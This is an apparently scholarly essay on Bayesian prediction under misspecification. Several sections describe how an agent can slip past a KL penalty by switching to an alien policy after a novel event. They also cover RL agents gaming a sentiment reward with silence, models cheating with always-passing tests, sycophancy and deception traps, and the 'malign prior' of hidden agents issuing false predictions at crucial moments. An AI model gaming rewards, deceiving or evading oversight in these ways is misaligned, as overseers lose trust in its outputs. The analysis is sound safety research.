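In their setting, trusted humans take the first actions in a long history. A Solomonoff predictor learns from these actions and serves as the base model. An agent then takes over and maximizes a utility function U, subject to a limit on its total KL divergence from the imitator for the rest of its life. Let E be an event that has never happened before. When E occurs, for any value v below the highest achievable, there is a policy worth more than v whose total divergence from the imitator is less than

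Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(v · ξ) + d bits.

Here K is the length of the shortest program that computes something, ξ is the probability that the predictor gives to the history so far, and d is a small constant. The proof has five steps:

1. Write a program that searches for a policy worth more than v and then follows it. Call this policy g.
2. For every model in the class, construct a variant that makes the same predictions until E happens and predicts g's actions afterwards. This adds at most Δ bits to the model's program.
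3. Each extra bit halves the prior weight, so every variant starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of its original.
4. Until E happens, a variant and its original make identical predictions, so no data can change the ratio of their weights.
5. When E happens, the variants therefore hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight. The imitator gives any sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that g gives it, so following g costs at most Δ bits.

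Step 2 needs a class of all programs, because a smaller class can contain a model without containing its variant. Step 5 uses the same inequality as Hutter's bound for the realizable case. A mixture can't predict much worse than any of its members, so it learns quickly if one of them is true. The same inequality also allows an agent to follow an alien member while staying close to the mixture.

The penalty does not depend on how long the agent lives. If Δ were 100 bits (69 nats), the average over a million actions would be only 0.00007 nats per action. The agent can also save its whole allowance until E happens by imitating humans, which incurs no penalty.

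More training data helps only by using up the simple events, and it helps very little because new ones keep coming. For example, "the trillionth action" takes very few words to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

The conclusion that the agent is dangerous depends on two further premises. The agent must be capable enough to find a policy like g, and near-maximal reward must require something harmful, such as seizing control of the process that assigns the reward. Cohen and colleagues consider it fairly plausible that only unsafe strategies could secure near-maximal reward permanently. If harmless strategies could too, a weak constraint would matter much less.

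### What a limited class changes

The proof doesn't use the demonstrators' true policy, so it doesn't matter whether the model class contains that policy. The result depends on W, the posterior weight on models that would follow g from then on. For any class, following g adds at most ln(1/W) nats of KL divergence from the predictor. If the class contains all programs, W is at least 2^(−Δ), but in a limited class W may be much smaller, or zero.

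Suppose a person has had 1,000 chances to press a red button and has never pressed it. Each model in the class has a fixed probability of pressing, and the prior over that probability is uniform from 0 to 1. The imitator then assigns the next press a probability of 1/1,002. An agent that pressed the button 100 times in a row would incur a penalty of about 332 nats.

We can now add one model, "never press for the first 1,000 chances, then always press", with a prior weight of one in a million. Its weight rises to about one in a thousand over the first 1,000 chances because it predicts them all perfectly. After that, pressing the button adds at most 6.9 nats of loss in total, whether it happens 100 times or forever.

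Real networks can't represent every program, but the argument may not require them to. Ordinary text is full of lists, refrains and repeated formats, so a good language model learns to continue whatever pattern its context has established. It behaves as if its run-time class included many hypotheses of the form "from here on, keep doing this". An agent can exploit these hypotheses to switch to simple, repetitive behavior with little penalty.

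A complicated plan incurs only a small KL penalty if the base model gives its later steps a high probability once it has begun, which requires the model to work out the plan or at least recognize it. With a weak base model, the agent might incur a penalty at every step. This suggests that KL regularization could become less protective as base models improve, even if its strength stays the same.

Misspecification can also weaken the constraint. If no model in the class captures the demonstrators' caution in a new situation, the imitator may assign a high probability to a harmful action, and the constraint would then barely penalize the agent for taking it.

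Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the base model with their imitator that asks for help. As long as the true model stays on the imitator's list of candidate models, any policy close to the imitator is at least as close to the demonstrator. This remedy therefore depends on realizability, although the theorem about the danger does not.

### A teacher who says nothing

Cohen and colleagues looked for the same effect in Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model that was close to the state of the art at the time. In a written conversation between a teacher and a student, the unmodified model wrote the student's lines and a reinforcement learning agent wrote the teacher's. After each student reply, the agent received a reward between 0 and 1, based on a separate sentiment classifier's score of how positive the reply was. Each episode lasted 256 tokens.

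The base model was Mixtral itself. A fixed penalty per token was hard to tune because the agent either ignored it or learned nothing, so the researchers built a policy whose total divergence could not exceed 10 or 20 nats per episode. They trained three agents with the 20-nat limit and four with the 10-nat limit, and discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others.

The agents learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and empty replies leave room for more replies. With 20 nats, the agent used much of its allowance on the first few silences. After that, the base model assigned a high probability to continued silence, so staying silent used almost none of the allowance. The agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. With 10 nats, the agent tried the same strategy with moderate success.

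GPT-3.5 compared transcripts and chose the base model's over the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time and over the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time. Cohen and colleagues also retrained the agents on episodes twice as long with the same total allowed divergence, which halved the average divergence per token. The 10-nat agents still gave empty replies about as often as before, and the 20-nat agents gave them more often.

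A limit of 10 nats lets an agent consistently behave in a way that the base model would only once in about 22,000 episodes. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly stays silent after remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." They infer that the agent was closer to the base model than to the people whose text the base model learned from.

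This inference is plausible, but Cohen and colleagues did not measure the second divergence. Mixtral learned from all kinds of documents, including templates and blank forms in which one empty entry follows another, so the true distribution of its training text might also continue a run of silences. Cohen and colleagues also acknowledge that silence is simple, but not because it maximizes reward, so the experiment did not test their claim that near-optimal policies tend to be simple.

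The experiment does show that an agent can take a one-time penalty to switch a real network to a simple pattern, although the network's model class is limited. In a later experiment from *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), language models wrote programs and could cheat by defining their own test function that always passed. After reinforcement learning without regularization, one model cheated in 49.8% of its responses under a prompt that matched its training. A strong enough KL penalty reduced cheating to zero, but accuracy then stayed within three percentage points of the untrained base model's, so the penalty had blocked most of the useful learning too.

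### Agents inside short programs

The second argument concerns the predictor itself, even if no agent uses it as a base model. Christiano's claim is that the universal prior, the one used in Solomonoff induction, is "malign". *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* sets out the reasoning at length:

1. The prior favors short programs and ignores how long they take to run.
2. Some very short programs simulate whole universes with simple laws, and intelligent agents evolve in some of these.
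3. Some of these agents work out that their universe has a short program, so part of what happens there counts as a prediction in the universal prior.
4. They look for other universes where someone uses the prior to make important decisions, and arrange for their own universe to output accurate predictions of the data seen there.
5. Their program gains posterior weight. At a crucial moment, they output a false prediction that serves their own goals.

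An honest program would also need to be long, because it has to specify the laws and starting conditions of our universe and then locate one data stream in it, such as the readings of a certain camera. The hostile program specifies a different universe and a rule for reading its output. Agents in that universe find the camera by reasoning, which adds nothing to the length of the program.

Xu guesses that a universe with intelligent agents might take only 10 to 1,000 bytes to specify. The low figure comes from Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few rules, which programmers have implemented in extremely short programs. Xu estimates that the data used in any important decision would contain at least a million bytes.

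The agents also save bits by choosing their targets. Xu guesses that only one in a million to one in a billion universes use a version of the prior that favors the agents, and they can ignore the rest. They can also ignore unimportant decisions, which leaves perhaps one decision in a thousand. Together these choices save about 30 to 40 bits. All these figures are rough guesses, and the conclusion is sensitive to them because each bit doubles or halves a program's weight.

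### Disputes about the ideal case

In the malign prior argument, turning hostile adds no length to a program that predicts well, because the agents decide for themselves when to give a false prediction. The objection that a program that turns hostile must be longer than one that only predicts well does apply to the variants in Cohen and colleagues' proof, which need extra bits to specify when to switch.

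A better objection is that the agents can't observe which events in their universe the program outputs. The output rule could read any cell, at any time, in any encoding. If the agents can't tell whether an action produces a 0 or a 1, they can't send a message. Defenders reply that the agents can write the same message in many conspicuous places at once, and that this works if a larger share of the simple output rules reads those places than reads an ordinary camera on Earth.

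*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) explains why Cole Wyeth, long skeptical of the argument, partly changed his mind. Solomonoff induction does not assume that a computer inside the world is running it. Its hypotheses must therefore explain why its data come from a predictor's sensors and not, say, from the inside of a star. A universe whose inhabitants deliberately simulate predictors provides such an explanation. Wyeth reduces the dispute to whether the laws of such a universe take more bits to state than a pointer to our particular planet and predictor, which he finds unclear.

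Wyeth still doubts that the prior is malign in practice. The hostile universe must be simple, produce life fairly early, and have a lot of computing power, and its inhabitants must care about influencing other universes. They may also have to coordinate with other would-be manipulators. The hypothesis that someone will interfere at a crucial moment also loses weight each time such a moment passes normally, but it does so slowly, for much the same reason that simple unprecedented events never run out in Cohen and colleagues' theorem.

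The blogger nostalgebraist raises a more basic problem in *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024). The universal prior is uncomputable, so agents inside a program can neither calculate it nor simulate someone who uses it. At most they can study people who use a computable substitute. A practical substitute would have to penalize slow programs, and a program that simulates a universe whose inhabitants simulate other universes is extremely slow. Although the agents can influence the universal prior, they may therefore be unable to influence the priors that people actually use.

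Nostalgebraist objects that conclusions about ideal agents may not hold for real ones. The analogy is to physics, where setting a small quantity to zero sometimes changes the answer completely. Air has very low viscosity, but an analysis that ignores viscosity misses the thin layer of slow air next to a wing and gets the forces on the wing wrong. Similarly, pretending that the agents can compute the universal prior may change the answer completely.

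One commenter replied that rough reasoning is often enough. A chess program can choose good moves while treating its opponent's later replies as random, and an expert can guess how a government will choose among its advisers without simulating the government. Another commenter argued that an agent that reacts to a prediction of its own message may only be able to send noise. Neither side has produced a formal model that settles the matter.

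Neth's point about approximations also applies to hostile agents, who would target versions of the prior that happen to give their universe a short program. If approximations to different versions don't converge, the arbitrary choice of version could still help the agents or rule them out, however much data arrives.

In a review posted below Xu's essay, Vanessa Kosoy argues that the problem does not depend on the details of Solomonoff induction. She thinks it threatens any sufficiently powerful AI system that favors simple explanations, forms hypotheses directly about its own observations, and can reason about which civilizations might simulate it. Such a system could estimate in general terms what the inhabitants of other universes would want, without running those universes, and then act on the conclusion that it is probably in a simulation. In *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform*, she suggests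 an "atheist prior" that excludes simulation hypotheses, but warns that it might be very difficult to construct.

### Hostile models in a limited class

A limited class may contain no hostile programs. If the class excludes programs that run for more than a few hours, it excludes any that must simulate billions of years of evolution. A speed prior, which gives slow programs less weight, would have a similar effect. However, Xu notes that a fast program could still work by searching for a good predictor, and the search might find one with goals of its own.

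But the same time limit removes the honest program that simulates our universe. In the comments on Wyeth's post, one reader defended a predictor limited to short, fast programs because its total error would still exceed that of any program in the class by at most a bounded amount. The objections were that a time limit usually excludes our universe, and that the bound does not rule out a predictor with hidden goals. Such a predictor could be very accurate on average and still choose when to be wrong.

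The guarantee for the universal mixture in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) assumes that the data come from a computable source. If the true program is in the class, a hostile program's odds against it don't rise in expectation. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the data ever multiply those odds by a thousand is at most one in a thousand, so any initial advantage the hostile program has is unlikely to grow much.

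Suppose this advantage is 30 to 40 bits, or 21 to 28 nats. A lie means giving the true outcome a probability of one in a million when the honest program gives it a probability of nearly one. Each lie reduces the advantage by 13.8 nats, so the hostile program can tell only one or two before the advantage is gone, though even one might be a disaster.

If the model class lacks the true program, a hostile model's lead over the best honest model can grow. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the hostile model predicts ordinary data better by 0.01 nats per observation. After 100,000 observations it leads by 1,000 nats. It can then make 72 false predictions, each reducing its lead by about 13.8 nats, and still lead by about 5 nats. That leaves it with more than 99% of the weight if the other models are no better than the best honest one. If it goes back to predicting well, it gains enough to offset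 another false prediction about every 1,400 observations, so the total number of false predictions has no limit.

The regret bound holds throughout this example because it limits only the mixture's total loss relative to the best honest model, and 100,000 slightly better predictions offset the added loss from the lies. A developer who looked only at average log loss would therefore see nothing wrong.

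Nobody has shown that a realistic class contains a hostile model with such a lead. The calculation shows only that the bound on total error can't rule one out when the class doesn't contain the true model. Excluding slow programs reduces one risk but may increase the other, depending on whether the remaining honest models predict better than the remaining hostile ones.

Neither argument applies directly to neural networks. Sterkenburg observes that researchers have again begun to cite Solomonoff induction to try to explain deep learning, but stresses that no prior is absolutely universal, because every prior expresses assumptions about the world. A network's implicit preferences may differ from a preference for short programs in the respects that matter here. Training also produces one network rather than a weighted mixture, so a lead in nats has no direct counterpart. The nearest equivalent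 of a malign hypothesis would be a network containing a process with its own goals, which predicts well in training and errs deliberately when the stakes are high. Low average loss would not rule out such a network, but we cannot estimate from the malign prior argument how likely training is to find one.

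## Predictors whose outputs change their own data

Most of the convergence results so far assume that the predictor's outputs do not affect what it later observes. This is reasonable for a network trained on a fixed archive, but not for an assistant that learns from users' reactions to its answers. When outputs change the data, the KL-closest model depends on the predictor's outputs, which in turn depend on the model it has converged to.

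### Berk-Nash equilibrium

Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, describe the points where this circle closes. An agent repeatedly chooses an action x and observes an outcome. Let Q(x) be the true distribution of outcomes after x, and Q_θ(x) the distribution according to model θ. If the agent takes action x a fraction σ(x) of the time, the model's average divergence from the truth is

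K(σ, θ) = Σ σ(x) · KL( Q(x), Q_θ(x) ).

The behavior σ is a Berk-Nash equilibrium if there is a belief that meets two conditions:

1. Every action the agent takes is a best choice given the belief.
2. The belief puts all its weight on models that minimize K(σ, θ).

In one example, an instructor watches a student perform, gives praise or criticism, and then watches a second performance. The two performances are independent draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, so the feedback has no effect. But in all the instructor's models, the second performance equals the first plus an effect of the feedback plus noise. These models leave out regression to the mean, the tendency of ordinary performances to follow extreme ones. If the instructor praises above-average performances and criticizes the rest, students improve by 0.8 on average after criticism and get worse by 0.8 after praise.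 In the best-fitting model, therefore, criticism improves performance and praise worsens it.

An instructor who believes that criticism works better than praise will start to criticize good performances too. Suppose undeserved feedback carries a penalty of two points for every point by which the performance differs from the average. In equilibrium, the instructor criticizes every performance below 0.88, or about 81% of them. Acting on the false belief produces data that support it, as the apparent advantage of criticism over praise grows from 1.60 to 1.76. This happens because the instructor now praises only outstanding performances, which are followed by the largest declines on average.

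Acting on a false belief can also produce data that changes the belief. Suppose a seller can charge $2 or $10, and average sales are 34 at the low price and 2 at the high one, so average revenue is $68 or $20. The seller correctly assumes that sales fall in a straight line as the price rises, but underestimates how steep the line can be. After a long time at $2, the best-fitting model predicts revenue of $100 at $10, so the seller raises the price. After a long time at $10, every best-fitting model predicts more revenue at $2, so the seller lowers it again. Neither price is therefore stable. Esponda and Pouzo prove that an equilibrium always exists if the agent can randomize between actions. In this example, the seller charges $10 one time in 36 and $2 the rest of the time.

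Some false beliefs do no harm. In Esponda and Pouzo's example, a worker facing a progressive income tax wrongly believes that the tax rises linearly with income. The slope of the best-fitting line equals the true tax rate on the next dollar at the worker's income, so the worker still chooses the best level of effort. A worker who instead mistakes the average tax rate for the rate on the next dollar works too much.

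Untested false beliefs can survive even when the model class contains the truth. A diner who wrongly expects to hate a restaurant never goes there and never finds out. Economists call this a self-confirming equilibrium, and more experimentation would end it. The instructor, by contrast, keeps trying both praise and criticism and still draws the wrong conclusion, which requires misspecification.

### A model of sycophancy

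*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applies this theory to AI systems. Its main example is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong. At each step, the agent either agrees with a mistaken user or honestly corrects the mistake. The agent's objective is to gain the user's approval, which follows agreement with probability p_S and correction with probability p_H.

Each of the agent's models has a single number θ. It gives agreement an approval probability of θ and honesty one of 1 − θ. The agent can therefore represent users who prefer agreement or users who prefer honesty, but not users who usually approve of both. The class contains the truth only if p_S and p_H add up to 1. If the agent agrees a fraction s of the time, the best-fitting value is

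θ* = s · p_S + (1 − s) · (1 − p_H).

The agent prefers to agree when θ* is above 0.5 and to be honest when it is below. The class is misspecified in all four of these cases:

| p_S | p_H | θ* if always agreeing | θ* if always honest | Long-run behavior | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | Honest | Honest |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | Either can persist | Honest |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | Keeps switching | Honest |
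| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.7 | Agrees | Agree |

In the first case, the agent ends up honest even though its model is wrong. In the last case, even an agent with correct beliefs would be sycophantic, so the problem is the reward.

In the second case, the agent gets trapped. It always agrees, gets approval 60% of the time, and concludes that honesty would get 40%, when the true figure is 80%. A little experimentation doesn't help. If the agent is honest 10% of the time, θ* is 0.56, so it expects approval for 44% of its honest answers but still receives it for 80%. It would have to be honest more than a quarter of the time to escape. An agent that tracked the two approval rates separately could also get stuck if it never tried honesty, but any steady amount of experimentation would free it. Xu and colleagues compare their agent with one that already knows both rates, which overstates how much of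 the problem misspecification causes.

They conclude that safety requires p_H above 0.5 and p_S below it, and that making honesty more rewarding than agreement is not enough. The second conclusion holds for their agent, but the 0.5 threshold comes from the agent's assumption that the two rates add up to 1. If it assumed a sum of 0.8, the threshold would be 0.4.

### Does the behavior really cycle?

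Xu and colleagues report that the third case has no equilibrium and predict that the agent will oscillate, but they count only single actions as equilibria. If the agent agrees 25% of the time, θ* is exactly 0.5, so this mixture is an equilibrium in Esponda and Pouzo's sense.

Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, work out what a Bayesian who remembers everything would do. In an example with the same structure as the third case, the agent never stops switching actions, but the fraction of time it spends on each converges. They also prove, under regularity conditions, that beliefs converge whenever the models differ in only one number. The sycophancy agent would therefore settle into agreeing 25% of the time. It would expect approval for half of its answers but receive it for 35%.

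Lasting cycles are possible in richer settings. In another of their examples, an agent has three actions and wrongly believes that none of them affects the outcome. Taking any one action for long enough shifts the average outcome so that the agent prefers the next action, and after the third it prefers the first again. The fractions of time spent on each action therefore cycle forever. Each cycle takes longer than the last because the agent needs more new data to outweigh a longer history.

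### A model of deception

In Xu and colleagues' second model, an honest action pays 10, while a deceptive one pays 100 if it succeeds and −100 if someone catches it. Deception pays more on average only if the chance of getting caught is below 45%. Suppose the true chance is 80%, so that deception loses 60 on average. If the agent can only represent chances up to 10%, its best-fitting belief is 10%, so it expects deception to pay 80 and keeps deceiving no matter how often it is punished. An agent that can only represent chances above 90% is always honest, even if nobody ever catches deception, in which case it gives up 90 points each time.

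A third agent can represent chances from 10% to 60%. Xu and colleagues call its alignment brittle, because honesty is an equilibrium but deception is still "rationalizable". An action is rationalizable if it belongs to a set in which each action is a best choice under some belief that best fits the data from some mixture of the set's actions. Xu and colleagues rely on a theorem that any action a Bayesian learner keeps returning to is rationalizable, provided that the learner's beliefs concentrate on the best-fitting models and its choices become optimal given those beliefs.

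The converse is false, as this agent shows. If its prior covers the whole range, every deceptive act gives it evidence about the chance of getting caught. Repeated deception would push its belief toward 60%, and it would then stop. It would not start again, because honest actions provide no evidence that could change its belief. A Bayesian learner would therefore deceive only finitely many times. Xu and colleagues define a safe system as one with no unsafe rationalizable actions. Under the theorem's assumptions, a system that meets this definition cannot be persistently unsafe, but some systems that would stop by themselves fail to meet it.

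### Experiments on six models

Xu and colleagues tested both models on Qwen2.5-72B, Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 Nano. The networks' weights stayed fixed, so each network learned only from its prompt, which listed its last ten actions and their results.

In the sycophancy experiment, a simulated user stated a false belief, for example that the Earth is flat, and the network chose to agree or to correct it. The prompt told it to maximize a user satisfaction score and to look at the history to see what earned reward. The researchers tried a ten-by-ten grid of approval rates, with ten runs of 50 steps at each point, and measured behavior over the last fifth of each run. The results resembled the theory's four regions:

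- When only honesty usually earned approval, the typical rate of sycophancy was near zero.
- When only agreement did, sycophancy was nearly total.
- When both did, the results varied widely between runs.
- When neither did, the networks switched answers most often.

These results don't show that the networks confuse honesty with disagreement. Consider an agent that tracks a separate approval rate for each answer over the last ten steps, and assumes 50% for any answer it hasn't tried in that time. If both answers usually earn approval, it tends to keep giving the same one. If neither does, the rate for whichever answer it is giving tends to fall below 50%, so it keeps switching. This agent's short memory produces the same four regions, with the same boundaries. A better test would use a history of 80 agreeing answers with 60% approval and 20 honest ones with 80% approval. The one-number agent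 would continue to agree, since θ* is 0.52, while an agent that tracked both rates would choose honesty.

In the deception experiment, the networks chose between exploiting a security weakness and reporting it, with the payoffs given above. Prompts assigned the networks their beliefs. The "overconfident" networks exploited the weakness nearly every time, even when detection was certain. The "pessimistic" ones almost never did, even when there was no risk. The "conflicted" ones exploited it less as the risk of detection rose, but often still did so to some extent when the risk was above 45%.

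But the overconfident prompt instructed the network to put the risk below 10% and to rarely update this belief, "even after failures". A network that follows its instructions would behave as reported whether or not the theory is true. The experiment shows that a prompt can override ten steps of evidence, but it doesn't show that any network has such limits without the prompt. Ten observations also can't produce the concentrated beliefs that the theorem requires, and language models only roughly follow Bayes' rule, even on coin tosses. The sycophancy model is best read as showing that this kind of trap is possible, while whether real networks fall into it is still open.

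### Mistaking outputs for evidence

A predictor that also acts can go wrong even if its model of the data is perfect. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. Each box is equally likely to hold the prize. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A predictor learns from records of the expert's choices and their results, but not of what the expert knew. It correctly learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize.

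Now the predictor imitates the expert by sampling a box from its own predictions. Suppose it picks box 1. In all its data, the prize is in box 1 whenever box 1 is chosen, so it predicts a prize with certainty, although the true probability is 1/2. Ortega and colleagues call this error self-delusion.

Let θ be the location of the prize and a the choice. When the expert chooses, Bayes' rule gives

P(θ | a) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ).

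The last factor doesn't belong there when the predictor chooses the action a, because it chooses without access to θ. The choice is an intervention, written do(a), and gives no evidence about θ, so P(θ | do(a)) equals P(θ). After the predictor observes the result o, its posterior over θ should be proportional to P(θ) · P(o | θ, a).

The error can build up over a long text. Suppose that each statement an author makes about some yes-or-no question is correct 75% of the time, independently of the others. A predictor that starts with equal probability on each answer generates 20 such statements and updates on each as if the author had written it. In about 90% of runs, it ends up assigning more than 99% probability to one answer, which is as likely to be wrong as right. Since the probability it assigns to each answer does not change on average, it would pass the martingale test that Falck and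 colleagues used.

Conditioning a predictor on success can cause the same error. In records of people who chose between a certain $60 and a coin toss for $100, everyone who ended up with $100 would have taken the gamble. A predictor conditioned on "won $100" would therefore gamble too, even though the gamble is worth only $50 on average.

This error can occur without misspecification, and a richer class of distributions over the same records would not fix it. The correct update depends on what causes what. If opening a box made the prize appear in it, the choice would be evidence about the prize. The error disappears when the context already reveals the hidden fact, so it should matter less for prompts that describe the situation fully. Ortega and colleagues also show that supervised training can teach a network to treat its own actions as interventions, if the error signals for those actions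 are counterfactual.

### Self-fulfilling forecasts

A forecast can also change the event it is about. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a bank that charges a customer more interest because it expects a default, which makes the default more likely. They call a model performatively stable if no other model in the class has a lower expected loss on the data that result from using it. For a single published probability q, let f(q) be the event's real probability once people have seen the forecast. If the forecaster can publish any probability, stability means that

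q = f(q).

One of their examples, with numbers filled in, has f(q) = 0.6 + 0.2 · (q − 0.5). A forecaster that starts at 50% and repeatedly retrains on the results moves to 60%, 62% and 62.4%, converging to 62.5%. That forecast is stable and calibrated, but it doesn't have the lowest loss. A forecast of 66.7% makes the real probability 63.3%, and its expected squared error is slightly lower (0.2333 compared with 0.2344) because the event has become easier to predict. A system that optimized its loss after deployment would therefore learn to forecast a higher probability than the real one.

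Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable model when the loss function curves strongly enough and the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model. The stable model is then also close to the model with the lowest loss.

Stronger feedback can produce several stable forecasts. Suppose a bank run has a 10% chance if the published forecast is below 50%, and a 99% chance otherwise. Forecasts of 10% and 99% are then both perfectly calibrated, and retraining leads to whichever one is on the same side of 50% as the first forecast. Choosing between them by log loss would favor the bank run, because an almost certain event is easier to predict. The average loss is 0.06 nats for the 99% forecast and 0.33 for the 10% forecast. The consequence-invariance that Bengio and colleagues require of training excludes such selection. But accuracy isn't a sufficient basis for deciding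 which forecast to publish, so someone has to choose on other grounds, such as which outcome is better.

There may also be no stable forecast. If drivers avoid a road whenever the predicted chance of a traffic jam is at least 50%, the real chance might be 20% after such a forecast and 80% after a lower one. With retraining, the forecast then alternates between 80% and 20% forever. If the real chance f(q) changed continuously with the forecast q, at least one stable forecast would exist, because f(q) would have to equal q somewhere between 0 and 1. For models with many parameters, *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that under strong feedback a stable model may not exist or may be computationally intractable to find.

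The forecasters in these examples can state any probability, so the problems don't come from misspecification. If the model class is also too small, a stable model is only the best fit in that class to the data it produces, as in a Berk-Nash equilibrium, and it may not be calibrated.

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) assumes that part of what the model predicts doesn't depend on the model, such as the intrinsic quality of a product that the model also helps to promote. With suitable regularization, retraining then converges to the direction of this stable signal, however large the model's own influence is by comparison. Hardt uses this to explain why language models can remain stable when they train on text that models wrote. The guarantee covers only the signal's direction, which for a linear score is enough to rank products by quality but not to give calibrated probabilities.

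## Generalized Bayes and other repairs

Statisticians have proposed several changes to Bayes' rule for cases where no model in the class is true. Most are meant to reduce false confidence, and some change which model the predictor learns. Hazards that do not appear in the data, like corrosion in the chemical plant example, are harder to deal with.

### Bayes' rule as a trade-off

A posterior weight is usually read as the probability that a model is true, which makes little sense if every model is false. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker offered another reading in 2016, and Jewson builds a survey of the field around it. The posterior is the set of weights q that minimizes

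Σ q(m) · L(m) + KL(q, w),

where L(m) is the total log loss of model m on the data and w is the prior. The sum is small when the weight is on models that fit well, and the KL term is small when the weights stay near the prior.

To recover Bayes' rule, let w*(m) = w(m) · e^(−L(m)) / Z, where Z makes the weights sum to one. The expression above then equals KL(q, w*) − ln Z, which is smallest when q = w*. Since e^(−L(m)) is the probability m assigned to the data, w* is the ordinary posterior.

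This derivation doesn't involve a true model. It justifies the posterior to anyone who accepts these measures of fit and of distance from the prior, and there are arguments for both. Among scores that favor the true distribution, log loss is the only one that depends solely on the probability assigned to the outcome that occurred. The KL term ensures that updating on two batches of data in turn gives the same result as updating on both at once.

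However, the new reading does not change any posterior weight. With two coins of biases 0.3 and 0.7 and equal prior weights, moving all the weight to one coin adds at most ln 2 (0.69 nats) to the KL term. After 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, chance alone typically gives one coin an advantage of tens of nats in the other term, so the predictor still becomes sure of a false hypothesis.

### Giving the data less weight

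The simplest repair multiplies L(m) by a number η, called the learning rate. (The step size in neural network training has the same name but is unrelated.) The weights become proportional to

w(m) · m(D)^η.

A rate of 1 gives Bayes' rule, and at a rate of 0 the weights never leave the prior.

A learning rate can exactly correct an interval of the wrong width. When a model assumes a variance of 1 and the true variance is 4, a rate of 1/4 makes the posterior variance four times as large, so 95% intervals for the center contain it 95% of the time instead of 67%. The same rate corrects for a dataset that contains every observation four times. When a model has several parameters, each may need a different correction, and Jewson notes that a single rate generally can't provide them all.

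The correction hardly affects predictions. The model still gives the next measurement a variance of about 1, so its prediction intervals remain too narrow. McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive performance of power posteriors*, prove more generally that once the posterior concentrates on one model, all learning rates within a fixed range lead to nearly the same predictions. They mention a proposed remedy that also raises each model's predictive distribution to the power η. After rescaling, this would give the next measurement the correct variance of 4.

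For the 0.3 and 0.7 coins, a low rate only delays the false confidence. At a rate of 0.1, the predictor is more than 99% sure of one coin in about 8% of runs after 1,000 tosses, 58% after 10,000 and 96% after a million. With a rate ten times lower, the same false confidence takes a hundred times as many tosses to develop.

To permanently prevent the posterior from concentrating, the learning rate has to fall as data accumulate. Miller and Dunson's coarsened posterior has this effect. It allows for small errors in the model by conditioning on the event that the model produces data close to those observed, rather than exactly equal to them. They approximate it with a learning rate of c/(c + n), where n is the number of observations and c is a constant, so the data never count for more than c observations.

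With c = 100 and 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, the predictor gives heads a probability between 42% and 58% in about two-thirds of runs. More tosses bring the prediction closer to 50%, but only because the equal prior weights happen to be right. If the biases are 0.3 and 0.8, the weights should be 60% and 40% to predict 50%. Setting c to 100 puts almost all the weight on the 0.3 coin, while setting it to 10 gives a prediction of about 40%.

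### SafeBayes

SafeBayes is an algorithm that uses the data to choose a fixed learning rate. Grünwald and van Ommen tested it on their linear regression with easy points, where standard Bayes favored models with far too many features. It has four steps:

1. List some candidate rates. They used 25, ranging from 1 down to 1/256.
2. For each rate, go through the data in order, computing the posterior at each point from the points before it.
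3. Calculate each model's log loss on the current point, and average these losses using the posterior weights.
4. Add up the averages for each rate, and choose the rate with the lowest total.

Step 3 differs from ordinary Bayesian practice, which would score the averaged prediction. In the regression, bad models combined into an average with very low log loss, so scoring that average tends to select a rate near 1, where the trouble occurs. Standard Bayesian methods for choosing the rate fail for this reason. A rate does well in Step 3 only if most of the posterior weight is on models that are good individually.

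A low rate helps because it makes the update equivalent to standard Bayes with a class that contains the truth. Let p be the true distribution and m* the KL-closest model, and replace each model m with

p(x) · ( m(x) / m*(x) )^η.

For m* the ratio is 1, so its replacement is p itself. If η is low enough, the probabilities in every other replacement sum to at most one, and we can assign any missing probability to an outcome that never occurs. Writing down the class of replacements requires knowing p, but p and m* cancel in Bayes' rule, leaving exactly the weights w(m) · m(D)^η. The convergence theorems for the realizable case therefore apply, and the posterior converges to m*, though more slowly by a factor of about 1/η.

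In the regression, SafeBayes chose learning rates below 1 and quickly found the right number of features. It needed about twice as many data points as in the control experiment to reach the same squared error, which is reasonable when half the points carry almost no information. Allowing 100 features instead of 50 made little difference. When the model was correct, SafeBayes did only slightly worse than standard Bayes. In the 2014 version of their paper, Grünwald and van Ommen report that cross-validation, AIC and BIC, three common methods of choosing a model, also had serious problems with the easy points.

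SafeBayes doesn't help with the 0.3 and 0.7 coins. When the true coin is fair, each has an expected loss of 0.78 nats per toss, so the expected total in Step 4 is the same for every rate, and chance determines which rate is selected. An equal mixture of the coins would lose only 0.69 nats per toss, but Step 3 doesn't count this improvement because SafeBayes looks for the best single model.

### Four ways to set the rate

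*A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (Wu and Martin, 2020) compares SafeBayes with three other ways to choose the learning rate. One sets the rate so that the expected information gain equals what standard Bayes would gain if the model were correct. Another matches the posterior's spread to that of estimates obtained by randomly reweighting the data. The third, by Syring and Martin, resamples the dataset many times and adjusts the rate until 95% of the resulting 95% intervals contain the original estimate.

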